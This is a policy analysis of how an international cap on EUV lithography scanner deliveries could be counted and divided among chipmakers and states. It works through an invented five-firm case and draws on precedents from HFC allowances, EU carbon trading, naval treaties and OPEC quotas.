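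TNW's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks* quotes ASML's technology chief, Marco Pieters, as saying that the machines' productivity would rise by 40 percent "if we're going to pull it off as an industry". If he meant the stitched speed, it would rise from 135 wafers an hour to 189. For a layer that now takes three low-NA exposures, the scanner would then be worth about 2.5 units instead of 1.8. Patel and Koch report that Intel estimated a gain of 23 to 50 percent, which would make the scanner worth between 2.2 and 2.6 units.

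The plan for 12-inch masks is less firm than the word "agreement" suggests. Chen (2026) points out in *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks* that ASML issued a separate joint statement with each of the three companies, and only TSMC's had a schedule. The schedule is for a pilot line by 2031 and production-ready machines by 2033 (ASML, 2026). SK Hynix was still deciding whether to take part. Makers of masks, inspection tools and handling equipment would also have to change their products.

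States should therefore keep the rate at two until a large-mask scanner has passed a production test, and then set a higher rate for that model. Raising the rate for all high-NA scanners now would cut Intel's and the memory makers' shares because of an improvement they might not get for seven years. But if states promised never to raise it, high-NA buyers would get much more capacity in the 2030s for the same number of units.

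A cap could also make the plan more attractive to ASML. Patel and Koch estimated that selling one large-mask scanner instead of two ordinary high-NA ones would cost ASML $200–300 million in revenue. Under a binding cap, ASML might not be able to sell the second scanner anyway, and making each machine more valuable would be one of its few ways to grow.

### Replacements, resales, research machines and upgrades

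**Replacements** should count in full. If chipmakers could replace old scanners outside the cap, they would add capacity each time they swapped an older machine for a faster one. This would mainly benefit TSMC and Samsung, which have used EUV longest. If scanners last 15 years, a cap of 60 a year that includes replacements would eventually hold the world's total at 900 current low-NA scanners or their equivalent. With replacements outside the cap, the total would keep growing by 60 every year.

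Without an exemption for replacements, a country's chip industry might shrink as its machines wore out. That risk is probably years away, since fabs began using EUV in volume only around 2020 and Patel expects those machines to still be running in 2030. An exception for scanners lost to a fire or an earthquake would be reasonable, as long as inspectors confirmed the loss and the new machine was no faster than the old one.

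**Resold scanners** should not count toward the cap again, because a resale adds nothing to the world's printing capacity. ASML (2025) lists sales of used lithography systems separately in its quarterly results, so it already keeps the kind of record a cap would need. But resales move capacity between firms and countries, so states would have to register each one and update the scanner's owner and location. Otherwise, a country could exceed its quota by buying used machines. If ASML rebuilt a scanner to run faster before reselling it, the extra speed should count toward the cap.

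**Research machines** are harder to separate from production machines. Intel installed its first high-NA scanner at a research site in Oregon, and it now uses high-NA in the same state to make processors it sells. An exemption for anything a chipmaker calls research would be easy to abuse and would mostly help firms large enough to run a research fab. The exemption should cover only shared laboratories that sell no chips, such as imec. If a laboratory later sold its scanner to a chipmaker, the buyer would have to use an entitlement.

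**Field upgrades** could undermine the cap more than all of these. Tom's Hardware reports that the current low-NA model started at 195 wafers an hour and that customers can upgrade it to 230, which adds 0.15 of a scanner unit. If chipmakers owned 400 such scanners and upgraded them all, they would gain the equivalent of 60 new machines, divided in proportion to the scanners each firm owned.

Demand for upgrades is already strong. ASML's service and upgrade sales in the second quarter of 2026 were €300 million above its forecast, mainly because of upgrades, its finance chief said in a video interview (ASML, 2026).

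Upgrades should therefore use up units of the cap in proportion to the speed they add. A scanner that has already counted as a full unit should be allowed to reach 230 wafers an hour without using more units. There is a precedent for regulating upgrades this closely. Tom's Hardware reports that export rules stop ASML from raising the throughput of its installed machines in China by more than 1 percent. The same threshold would exempt ordinary repairs here. Fabs could still gain some speed in ways ASML does not control, for example by using a film that needs less light.

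### An invented case

The rules for dividing a cap are easier to compare with fixed numbers. In this invented case, states have agreed on a cap of 60 scanner units for one year. Five chipmakers, A to E, together have 400 scanners and request 110 more, which they would put in four states, W to Z. Every machine is a current low-NA scanner, counts as one unit and has a list price of $200 million. Nobody upgrades, replaces or resells a scanner during the year.

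Each cell gives the number of scanners already in place, followed by the number requested.

| Firm | State X | State Y | State Z | State W | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 / 35 | 10 / 10 | – | – | 200 / 45 |
| B | – | 0 / 5 | 100 / 25 | – | 100 / 30 |
| C | – | – | 60 / 20 | – | 60 / 20 |
| D | – | 40 / 10 | – | – | 40 / 10 |
| E | – | – | – | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 |
| **Total** | 190 / 35 | 50 / 25 | 160 / 45 | 0 / 5 | 400 / 110 |

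The numbers are simplified but realistic in size. A requests 45 scanners, the number an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen estimated TSMC would want in 2027, according to LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. The analyst expected TSMC to get 38 of the 88 that ASML would make. The requests total 110 scanners, the number of low-NA scanners ASML hopes to be able to build in 2028.

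The cap leaves 50 scanner requests unfilled, worth $10 billion at list price. At Patel's rate of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, those 50 machines could have made chips for about 14 gigawatts of AI data centres a year if used for nothing else.

A state can host several firms, some of which also operate elsewhere. A has most of its scanners in X but wants ten more in Y, where it already has ten. B has never had a scanner in Y and wants five there. D operates only in Y and owns 40 of the 50 scanners in the state. Y's government could therefore win a large quota based on D's scanners and then give much of it to A and B.

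## Shares based on existing fabs and past purchases

The simplest way to divide the 60 scanner units in the invented case is by what each chipmaker already has. Under this method, which economists call grandfathering, firms receive free entitlements in proportion to their past holdings or purchases. An entitlement is the right to take delivery of one scanner unit. The baseline is the date or period used to measure those holdings or purchases.

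firm's entitlements = cap × (firm's baseline amount / all firms' baseline amounts combined)

A owns 200 of the 400 scanners in place, so it gets 60 × 200/400 = 30 entitlements. If the baseline is signed orders instead, and all 110 requests are signed orders, A's 45 orders give it 60 × 45/110, or about 24.5.

| Firm | Scanners in place | Scanners requested | Entitlements by installed base | Entitlements by orders |
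|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 45 | 30 | 24.5 |
| B | 100 | 30 | 15 | 16.4 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 9 | 10.9 |
| D | 40 | 10 | 6 | 5.5 |
| E | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.7 |

Dividing by installed base gives A two-thirds of the scanners it asked for, C less than half and E none. Dividing by orders gives every firm 55 percent of its request. The choice of baseline is worth 5.5 scanners to A, or $1.1 billion at list price. (Firms could carry fractions of a scanner over to the next year.)

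### What each baseline rewards

Allocating scanners by installed base would favour firms that adopted EUV early and on a large scale. TSMC would gain the most because of its large fleet. States could get the numbers from ASML's delivery records, but ASML does not publish how many scanners each customer owns, so outsiders can't calculate the actual shares.

**Recent deliveries** favour whoever is expanding now, including the memory makers. According to heise, South Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix, accounted for 45 percent of ASML's sales in the first quarter of 2026, and memory makers accounted for about half. Those figures include DUV machines, and one quarter is too short for a fair baseline. Even a full year can mislead, so an average over several years would be safer. If five of the 48 EUV scanners sold in 2025 had arrived a few weeks later, a tenth of the year's deliveries would have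 moved into 2026.

Basing shares on **signed orders** would favour firms with large plans and enough cash for deposits. It would also help memory makers, whose orders recently overtook those for logic, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*. Orders are the best guide to what firms expect to need, but they are also the easiest baseline to inflate.

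Basing shares on **wafer output** would favour firms that use their scanners heavily. A firm whose newest fab was still starting up would be at a disadvantage, and inspectors would have to monitor production. Firms can also manipulate output. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, cite work by Branger and colleagues which found that some European plants raised production to reach the minimum output needed to qualify for free carbon allowances.

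Baselines that count machines would also disadvantage a chipmaker that got more wafers out of each scanner instead of buying more, because its baseline would be smaller. Similarly, IETA (2023), a business association for emissions trading, notes that free carbon allowances based on past emissions can penalise companies that cut emissions early.

### How the United States divided refrigerant allowances

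The closest precedent for dividing a capped product by past purchases is the US programme for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that are also potent greenhouse gases. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of December 2020 requires an 85 percent cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036. Companies need allowances to make or import HFCs, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues the allowances for free.

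EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2023) sets out the method for allocating allowances from 2024 to 2028. The agency averages each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, divides that by the sum of all companies' averages, and multiplies the result by the number of allowances available. Companies also had to have been active in 2021 or 2022. Using each company's best years softens the effect of a bad one, but it makes the averages add up to more than the market's usual size. This is probably one reason established companies received only 68.2 percent of their averages in 2023, when the national cap was still 90 percent of its baseline.

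Newer importers wanted EPA to count 2020 and 2021 as well, because they had grown since 2019. EPA refused, partly because of the pandemic and partly because it believed companies had stockpiled HFCs once they saw a cap coming. Imports in 2021 were about 215 percent of the 2020 level. Five companies accounted for roughly 97 percent of the net increase, and 14 at least doubled their imports.

The importers replied that averaging would prevent one unusual year from distorting the shares. EPA pointed out that this fails if a company's top three years include two inflated ones. For example, a company that normally imports 100 tonnes a year could double its three-year average to 200 tonnes by importing 250 tonnes in each of two years.

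In *IGas Holdings, Inc., et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld EPA's choice, accepting that 2020 was unrepresentative and that changing the baseline could disrupt the market. Another challenger, an importer, complained that the rule gave other companies more than 20 percent of its market share. The Supreme Court declined to hear the importer's appeal in June 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*.

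Baselines reflect the market less accurately as they age. EPA's *HFC Allowances* shows that the agency still used 2011–2019 data to divide the allowances for 2027, so a company's share depends partly on what it sold 16 years earlier.

EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026) shows that most companies have also left some allowances unused. Honeywell's refrigerant business, now called Solstice, used 42 percent of its production allowances in 2022 and 45 percent in 2025. This doesn't prove that the shares were wrong, since making HFCs also requires consumption allowances, which are scarcer. Unused allowances expire at the end of the year. If a chipmaker let a scanner entitlement expire in the same way, ASML could have an empty production slot while other customers waited. States would need a deadline for returning unwanted entitlements, well before ASML started building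 the machines.

EPA kept the freedom to change companies' shares of HFC allowances, whereas its earlier programme for ozone-depleting chemicals gave companies baselines that lasted for the whole phase-out. HFC allowances are valid for one year and companies cannot save them, according to AHRI (2023), an industry association. They are also not property rights (EPA, 2025). A scanner cap should copy both features, because otherwise chipmakers could demand compensation whenever states lowered the cap or changed the baseline.

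### The rush before a cap

The importers' behaviour in 2021 fits a general model by Costello and Grainger, in which firms that expect grandfathering increase the activity that will earn them a larger share. The prospect of a cap can therefore make the problem temporarily worse than if nobody had proposed one. In a simulation based on 4,898 fishing firms on the high seas, the expectation of grandfathered fishing rights reduced fish stocks below their unregulated level.

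A scanner cap could have a similar effect. Suppose states in the invented case announce that next year's orders will determine the shares. If C alone doubles its order from 20 to 40, its entitlements rise from 10.9 to 18.5. If everyone doubles their orders, the shares stay the same, but ASML has 220 orders and cannot tell how many reflect real demand.

Deposits would not reliably stop this. One extra order would bring C about 0.44 of an entitlement a year. If an entitlement is worth $100 million, C would gain about $44 million in the first year, slightly less than a $50 million deposit. If the shares lasted two years, C could place an order it never meant to keep, lose the deposit, and still make a profit.

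The installed base is harder to inflate because a firm has to take delivery of a real scanner. Still, adding one scanner before the baseline date would give D about 0.135 more entitlements a year. Over ten years, these would be worth $135 million, compared with the scanner's list price of $200 million. The ten-year gain would be $75 million for A and $150 million for E. A would gain least because the extra scanner would partly dilute its larger existing share.

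ASML's limited output would restrain such a rush, but buyers would probably bid up prices and compete harder for early delivery dates. Firms might also hurry to upgrade older scanners if the baseline counted speed.

The obvious solution is to use a cutoff date that has already passed when the cap is announced. Costello and Grainger doubt that this still works in many markets, because firms have learned to expect caps and regulators often lack records of past use. They also note that governments sometimes choose later dates anyway. The EU announced its carbon market in 2001, then based the first free allowances on emissions from 2001 to 2004.

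Records would be less of a problem for EUV because ASML knows what it delivered, but it would be harder to tell a rush from normal demand. EPA could compare the jump in HFC imports with the previous record, when imports reached about 167 percent of the year before. ASML's customers are already placing record orders for other reasons. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* quotes Fouquet linking these orders to customers' confidence that AI demand will last.

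Basing shares on the scanners installed at the end of 2025 would be fairly safe. Chipmakers order scanners long before delivery, so they can have bought hardly any of those machines with a cap in mind. But this date would disadvantage the memory makers, whose biggest expansion came later. The date would also seem more unfair the longer states negotiated.

Costello and Grainger propose "reverse-grandfathering", which still gives firms free rights but rewards them for doing less before the market starts. Under such a rule, buying another scanner would reduce a firm's future share. This would remove the incentive to rush purchases, but TSMC would probably object to getting a smaller share because it had built more fabs. Basing shares on what firms had at a fixed past date seems easier to defend.

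### Why updating the baseline causes trouble

States could update the baseline every year to keep it current. In the invented case, the shares would stay the same if every firm used all its entitlements. After the first year, A would have 230 of 460 scanners, which is still half, and E would still have none.

Updating the baseline would, however, give firms a reason to take machines they didn't need. Suppose D can use only two of its six scanners this year and the other firms take the remaining four. With a fixed baseline, D gets six entitlements again next year. With an updated one, its share is 42 of 460 scanners, so it gets about 5.5. D might buy the extra machines and leave them in storage to avoid losing half an entitlement a year, worth perhaps $50 million.

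The EU tried to avoid this by basing carbon allowances on performance before 2005, so that companies would not expand production to get more. *The Ten-Year Rule*, by Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, points out that this leaves open what to do when a plant closes. Letting the owner keep the allowances subsidizes a plant that no longer exists, but taking them away gives owners a reason to keep old plants running. The same problem could arise when chipmakers retire worn-out scanners.

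Reviewing the baseline every five years or so, as EPA does, might be a reasonable compromise. Firms would still try to influence the next review, but a machine bought early in the period would bring no extra entitlements for several years.

### Windfall profits in European carbon trading

The EU emissions trading system, launched in 2005, requires power plants and factories to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, says free allowances covered more than 90 percent of industrial emissions.

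Free allowances can still raise prices. Suppose a cement maker has a free allowance that it could sell for €30. If it uses the allowance to make more cement, it gives up €30, just as if it had bought the allowance, so it has reason to add €30 to the price of the cement. If competitors do the same and customers keep buying, the company collects the extra €30 even though its allowance was free.

De Bruyn, Juijn and Schep (2021) estimated how much 15 industrial sectors in 19 countries gained in this and two other ways. They wrote their report, *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019*, for the environmental group Carbon Market Watch.

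| Source of extra profit, 2008–2019 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Receiving more free allowances than needed | €1.6 billion |
| Using cheaper international carbon credits | €3 billion |
| Passing the value of free allowances into prices | €26–46 billion |
| **Total** | **€30 billion to over €50 billion** |

Iron and steel companies gained the most, at €11.9–16.1 billion. This is also the least certain figure in the table, because it depends on how much of the carbon price companies passed on to customers. De Bruyn and colleagues subtracted profits lost to foreign competitors, but not what companies spent on cutting emissions.

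A cap on scanners would make advanced chips scarcer and more expensive however states allocated the entitlements, so giving them away would not protect chip buyers. The allocation method would mainly determine who kept the scarcity rent. At $100 million per entitlement, grandfathering in the hypothetical case would be a gift of $6 billion a year, half of it to A. ASML could take that money by raising its prices, so states that wanted to compensate chipmakers would also have to limit those prices.

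The EU has also found free allowances hard to withdraw. Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission proposed extending them beyond 2030. Industries that the EU's carbon charge on imports is meant to protect would keep some free allowances until 2038, 33 years after the emissions trading system began. If states grandfather scanner entitlements, they should set an end date from the start.

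### Do existing chipmakers deserve priority?

Supporters of grandfathering can argue that chipmakers spent tens of billions on fabs because they expected to be able to buy scanners. This is a serious argument for a company with a half-finished fab. It is much weaker for one that already owns many scanners, because under a delivery cap it could keep making chips with them even without entitlements to new ones, unlike a refrigerant importer without allowances, which has to stop importing. Signed orders and unfinished fabs therefore measure reliance better than the installed base does.

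Existing fabs may still need more scanners because newer chips use more EUV layers. Without them, a fab's other machines would sometimes sit idle. But the need is not proportional to the installed base. Suppose, for illustration, that a logic fab goes from 20 EUV layers to 22 and a memory fab from four to six, with the same number of wafers. The logic fab needs 10 percent more scanner capacity and the memory fab needs 50 percent more. Grandfathering by installed base would give both fabs the same percentage increase.

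Basing shares on past purchases may also make a cap easier to adopt politically. Free allocation by past emissions tends to make carbon trading more feasible, according to ICAP's *Allocation*, a guide from an international partnership of governments with carbon markets. Similarly, in the HFC programme, most companies that commented on a fee or an auction opposed it, and most allowance holders supported the 2011–2019 baseline. Winning over the five large buyers could remove much of the industry's opposition to a cap. But a cap also needs the support of governments, and a government paying for its first advanced fab has little reason to accept a formula that gives that fab no share.

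The formula would also keep the industry's structure the same over time. After ten years of the invented cap, A would have 500 scanners, B 250, C 150, D 100 and E none. Firms could still compete by designing better chips or getting more from each machine. Resale or a reserve for newcomers could allow shares to change. In the HFC market, new entrants received about 2.5 percent of the consumption cap in 2023. Without such measures, a badly run firm would keep its share and a better one could not overtake it.

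Basing shares on existing fabs and past purchases would also give the largest shares to the firms that had expanded fastest, which is awkward for a policy meant to slow the growth of AI computing. An early baseline date would limit the reward for recent expansion, but not for earlier growth. But those firms broke no rule, and states would have trouble explaining why such firms should get less than their competitors.

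### Orders signed before a cap

ASML's order book for 2027 is nearly full, so if a cap of 60 began that year and exempted signed orders, ASML would still deliver about 85 low-NA machines. The exemption would also reward buyers who ordered early because they suspected a cap.

Cancelling every order would be too harsh. In the hypothetical case, the cap leaves 50 orders unfilled. If each order carried a $50 million deposit, the deposits would total $2.5 billion. Some buyers would also have clean rooms ready. The law creating the cap would have to specify whether ASML must refund the deposits and whether customers could claim damages.

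A better rule would keep signed orders valid but require an entitlement for each delivery. EPA has a similar rule for HFCs. Importers have to use an allowance when the ship berths, so EPA counts arrivals rather than purchase contracts. With shares based on the installed base, A would receive 30 of its 45 scanners in the first year. It could then wait for the other 15 or cancel them for a full refund. E would get none of its five unless states had set aside some of the cap for new fabs.

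Some machines would also be nearly finished at ASML when the cap was announced. States could let buyers take these early by borrowing from the next year's entitlements. If A took all 45 scanners in the first year, it would get only 15 in the second. But if every firm could borrow freely, ASML might deliver all 110 at once and have little to ship a year later. Borrowing should therefore apply only to machines already in final assembly on the day of the announcement.

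Starting the cap in 2029 would avoid most of these disputes, because ASML is not yet taking orders for that year. But it would also give chipmakers about two years to buy as many scanners as they could.

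## Quotas for states

Governments would have to sign any agreement on a cap, and each would want to know how many scanners its own country could get. A state quota sets that number. But chipmakers also build fabs abroad, so the agreement has to specify which country's quota a scanner counts against when a Taiwanese company installs it in the United States.

### Which state a scanner counts against

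A scanner could count against the state where the fab stands, the state where its owner has its headquarters, or the states where people use the chips. Suppose TSMC takes ten scanners to Arizona in a year, and 70 percent of the chips they print end up in the United States, 10 percent in Taiwan and the rest elsewhere. (The figures are invented.)

| Scanners count by | United States | Taiwan | Others |
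|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the fab | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner's headquarters | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Use of the chips | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Under the location rule, TSMC's Arizona fabs would compete with Intel and Micron for the American quota, and Taiwan would lose none of its own quota when TSMC built abroad. Under the headquarters rule, every scanner TSMC sent to Arizona would leave one fewer for fabs in Taiwan, which would give Taiwan's government a strong reason to keep TSMC's scanners at home.

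In the invented case, suppose A has its headquarters in X, D in Y, B and C in Z, and E in W. If quotas follow the installed base, A's ten existing scanners in Y add 1.5 entitlements a year to the quota of whichever state counts them. Counting scanners by location gives X 28.5 entitlements and Y 7.5, while counting them by the owner's headquarters gives X 30 and Y 6.

Y might still prefer the headquarters rule. Under the location rule, it has to fit 25 requested scanners into a quota of 7.5. Under the headquarters rule, only D's ten requests count against Y's quota, while A's ten and B's five count against the quotas of X and Z. Y could then receive as many as 21 new scanners, or as few as six if X and Z kept theirs at home, so other governments would be deciding much of Y's industrial policy.

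The headquarters rule would also affect chipmakers other than TSMC. Micron's EUV scanners in Taiwan and Japan and Intel's in Ireland would count as American. The rule would have to go by headquarters rather than shareholders, since foreign investors hold most of TSMC's shares. It would also open a loophole, because a scanner at SK Hynix's memory fab in Wuxi, in eastern China, would count as South Korean. In 2021 US officials opposed a plan by the company to use EUV there.

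Counting by use has a precedent in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-damaging chemicals. The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. That works for gases in tanks, which customs officers can weigh. AI processors are harder to assign to one country, since one might be printed in Arizona, packaged in Taiwan and built into a server in Mexico, then run in Texas for a customer in Germany. States would also have to count the scanner against a country's quota years before anyone knew where its chips would be used.

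Location is the best of the three rules. Inspectors can check where a scanner is, and the host government is the one that can subsidise, inspect or seize it. States would need to update the register whenever a firm moved a machine abroad.

Taiwan's legal status complicates any state quota. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China, which claims the island, could argue that scanners there belong in a Chinese quota. A scanner agreement could use wording similar to what other international bodies have used for Taiwan. The World Trade Organization (WTO) admitted it as a "separate customs territory", and the commission that manages Atlantic tuna sets catch limits for "Chinese Taipei" alongside those for China and Japan.

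### What ASML's regional sales reveal

ASML already breaks down its sales by shipping destination, regardless of who owns the fab (*ASML Q3 2025 slides*, investor summary). In the third quarter of 2026, South Korea was the largest market for new machines, followed by Taiwan and China, according to 박's *ASML "2028년까지 반도체 장비 공급 부족"…韓 최대 시장* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. China's share of machine sales rose to 23 percent from 14 percent the quarter before, according to 蕃新聞's *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026). A year earlier, China had led with 42 percent and Taiwan had 30 percent.

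These figures cover all of ASML's machines, and China's share includes no EUV machines. In July ASML put its 2026 capacity for immersion DUV machines at about 130, twice its capacity for low-NA EUV machines.

Regional sales are a poor guide to a country's share of EUV deliveries, even when that country buys a lot of EUV. In the first quarter of 2026, South Korea accounted for 45 percent of ASML's sales, and EUV for two-thirds of its machine revenue, according to heise. South Korean fabs' share of EUV revenue could have been anywhere from about 18 percent, if they also bought every other machine ASML sold, to about 68 percent, if they bought only EUV.

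### Five ways to divide 60 scanners

To compare formulas, we assign each state in the invented case a population and a yearly economic output. X has 25 million people and an output of $1 trillion, Y has 325 million and $32 trillion, Z has 50 million and $2 trillion, and W has 100 million and $5 trillion. These figures loosely resemble those of Taiwan, the United States, South Korea and Japan.

| State | Requested | Installed base | Population | Economic output | Equal shares | Negotiated 10:8:10:2 |
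|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 35 | 28.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 15 | 20 |
| Y | 25 | 7.5 | 39 | 48 | 15 | 16 |
| Z | 45 | 24 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| W | 5 | 0 | 12 | 7.5 | 15 | 4 |

Setting quotas by installed base is grandfathering applied to countries. X would receive four-fifths of the scanners its fabs had requested, Y would receive 7.5 of the 25 that chipmakers planned to install there, and W would receive none.

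Dividing scanners by population fits the industry badly, though it sounds fairer. Y would get 14 more units than its fabs had requested and W seven more, so 21 of the 60 would have no buyer. If the spare units went to X and Z in proportion to population, X would end up with 10 and Z with 20. The formula would fit even worse if it covered the whole world. India has nearly 18 percent of the world's people and no fab that uses EUV, yet it would be entitled to more than ten scanners a year. If India could sell those rights for $100 million each, the formula would mainly be a way of paying it about $1.1 billion a year. That aim may be defensible, but states could pursue it more simply by paying India directly.

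Economic output has the same fault. Quotas based on chip output would again be close to the installed base, since most advanced chips are made in places that already have many scanners.

Equal shares depend heavily on what counts as one party. The European Union would get one share as a bloc and 27 if each member state counted separately. Equal shares also give W three times what it asked for. Redistributing its ten spare units equally among X, Y and Z would give each of them 18.3.

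A negotiated ratio can reflect half-built fabs, subsidies and alliances, which the other formulas leave out. But nobody can explain afterwards why Y got 16 and not 18, so every government has a reason to reopen the negotiation. Publishing a formula first and then negotiating limited corrections seems better. For example, states could start from installed base and add something for fabs already under construction.

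### Ships, refrigerants and oil

The best-known negotiated ratio is in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It limited total battleship and battlecruiser tonnage to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, or roughly 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. The United States based its proposal on the strength of existing fleets. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American figure and settled for 60, partly in return for a ban on new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew Japan would accept 60. In a negotiation over scanners, anyone who could see ASML's order book would have a similar advantage.

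Unfinished ships caused much of the trouble. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a battleship the Americans regarded as incomplete. To restore the balance, the Americans kept two more of their new ships and the British gained the right to build two. States should expect rivals to demand similar compensation when the first government asks for extra scanners for a half-built fab.

The treaty slowed the construction of battleships. But it limited only the size and guns of each cruiser, not the number a navy could build, and the powers began competing in cruisers instead. A scanner cap would have a similar gap if chipmakers could make additional advanced chips with DUV scanners. Japanese naval officers and politicians also resented their country's lower ratio as a mark of inferior status. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty.

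The Montreal Protocol dealt with latecomers more successfully. Industrial countries had to cut from their 1986 levels. Developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals got ten more years, within a limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, and calculated their baseline from 1995–97. A separate clause let a country add to its 1986 level the output of plants that were under construction or contract before the treaty was signed, provided it finished them by the end of 1990. This clause, which mainly suited the Soviet Union, is a good model for half-finished fabs because it required proof of an earlier commitment and set a deadline.

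Later baselines risk rewarding countries that expand their use before the baseline is set. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the protocol to HFCs, bases most developing countries' limits partly on their use in 2020–22, so a country that expanded its use quickly after agreeing to the rule earned a higher limit.

Money also helped bring in poorer countries. Since 1991 the protocol's Multilateral Fund has spent billions of dollars from industrial countries on helping developing countries switch to other chemicals. Both groups have the same number of seats on the committee that runs the fund. The protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which gives them a reason to join. Most poorer countries have no use for an EUV scanner, but they may well want access to AI computing. A charge of $10 million on each of 60 scanners a year would raise $600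 million annually to help pay for that access.

States may inflate the figures used to set their quotas if those figures remain open to negotiation. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) introduced oil quotas in 1982. In the mid-1980s Kuwait raised its stated oil reserves by around 40 percent without announcing a comparable discovery, and several other members soon made similar revisions. Many analysts suspect that they wanted larger quotas, since reserves were one factor in negotiating them. States would find it harder to overstate how many scanners they have, because ASML would keep the records, but they could exaggerate their plans for new fabs.

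The United Arab Emirates is a better parallel for Y. In July 2021 it held up a deal among OPEC and its partners because its baseline, about 3.2 million barrels a day, dated from October 2018, and it had since paid for more capacity. It won an increase to 3.5 million, and Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kuwait got higher baselines too. Angola disputed its quota in 2023 with less success and left the organisation. In November 2025 the group agreed on a procedure for assessing members' capacity, for setting 2027 baselines.

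Cheating should be less of a problem with scanner quotas than with OPEC's oil quotas, because a state that wants an extra scanner has to get it from ASML. An oil state can quietly pump more than its quota, and OPEC has no good way to punish it.

### Passing a quota on to chipmakers

Y has to divide its 7.5 units among A, B and D. If it divides them according to the scanners each company already has in Y, D gets 6, A gets 1.5 and B gets none. If it divides them according to requests, A and D get 3 each and B gets 1.5. Y could also give all 7.5 to D, its home company. D's scanners account for most of the quota, but D isn't guaranteed any of it, because Y could instead give all 7.5 to A if it cares more about having A's technology on its territory.

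If all four states divided their quotas among their firms by installed base, each firm would get the same allocation as under grandfathering by firm. State quotas therefore change who gets machines only if the states use a different formula to divide the supply among themselves, or if a government departs from past shares when it divides its own quota.

Existing treaties usually let governments divide their national quotas among companies. The Montreal Protocol limits each country's HFCs, and the United States gives its companies free allowances based on their past production and imports. The EU divides its limit among importers and producers, but since 2025 it has charged them €3 for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Governments could give chipmakers scanner entitlements for free, charge for them, or attach them to the subsidies they already pay for fabs.

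Foreign-owned fabs need some protection under state quotas. A government could attract a foreign chipmaker with subsidies, count that company's scanners towards the national baseline, and later give all the new machines to a domestic rival. An agreement should at least require each state to publish its criteria for allocating scanners and apply them regardless of ownership.

States would have to assign entitlements about two years ahead. By July 2026 ASML had sold nearly all the low-NA scanners it planned for 2027, so a government that divided each year's quota that January would be far too late.

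### China's share

China's share has to be a political decision because it depends so heavily on the formula used. China would get no scanners if quotas were based on past EUV deliveries, since ASML has never delivered one there, but it would get one of the largest quotas if they were based on population.

The case for giving China a quota of zero starts with current policy, which already allows it none. A larger quota would give China scanners it lacks today, which could have military uses, and would leave fewer for the other parties. It would also be hard to reverse, because the parties could stop servicing a scanner but could not take back what Chinese engineers had learned from it. Fouquet has called restrictions on the most advanced technology essential to protect know-how, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026).

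Fouquet added in the same interview that controlled deliveries make it easier to gauge and steer China's development. 蕃新聞 reports that he said in October 2026 that Chinese customers have no especially strong motive to develop substitutes while they can still buy from ASML. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese lithography makers have made little notable progress. Dassen similarly objected to the MATCH Act, a US bill that would press allies to tighten their controls on DUV machines. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), citing Reuters, reports him as saying that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology.

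ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it has an obvious interest in this argument. The argument also concerns machines that China can still buy. The ban on EUV sales since 2019 has already given China a motive to build its own EUV machines, and a few scanners a year would not satisfy a government that wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in December 2025 China told its fabs to source at least half of their equipment at home. Domestic lithography met only about 1 percent of the country's needs.

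A stronger case for a Chinese quota is that it could persuade China to join. Unless China joined, the cap would not cover any EUV machines it built itself. China would hardly accept a limit on those machines, and inspectors in its fabs, in return for a permanent quota of zero. Its machines would have to count in the same scanner units as ASML's, so ten that each printed 100 wafers an hour would use up about 4.3 units.

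If the parties offered China 4 of the 60 units, the other states' quotas would fall by a fifteenth, and X would have 26.6 instead of 28.5. After five years China would have 20 scanners. At Patel's rate of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, they could make chips for about 5.7 gigawatts of AI data centres a year if Chinese fabs ran them as well as TSMC does, which they probably would not for some time.

The parties could offer China finished AI chips instead of scanners. Chips become outdated within years, and suppliers can stop selling them if China breaks the agreement. China also cannot use them to make more chips, as it could with scanners. The offer would not raise the world's printing capacity, since the chips would come from scanners already under the cap.

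Offering chips instead of scanners has drawbacks for both sides. Chips provide computing power at once, whereas a Chinese fab would need years to get the same amount out of a new scanner, and they are harder to track. Because scanners accumulate, the chip offer would also have to grow. Matching the output of four scanners would take about 1.1 gigawatts of chips in the first year and 5.7 by the fifth. China may also not want to rely on foreign chips. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers, but Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying it.

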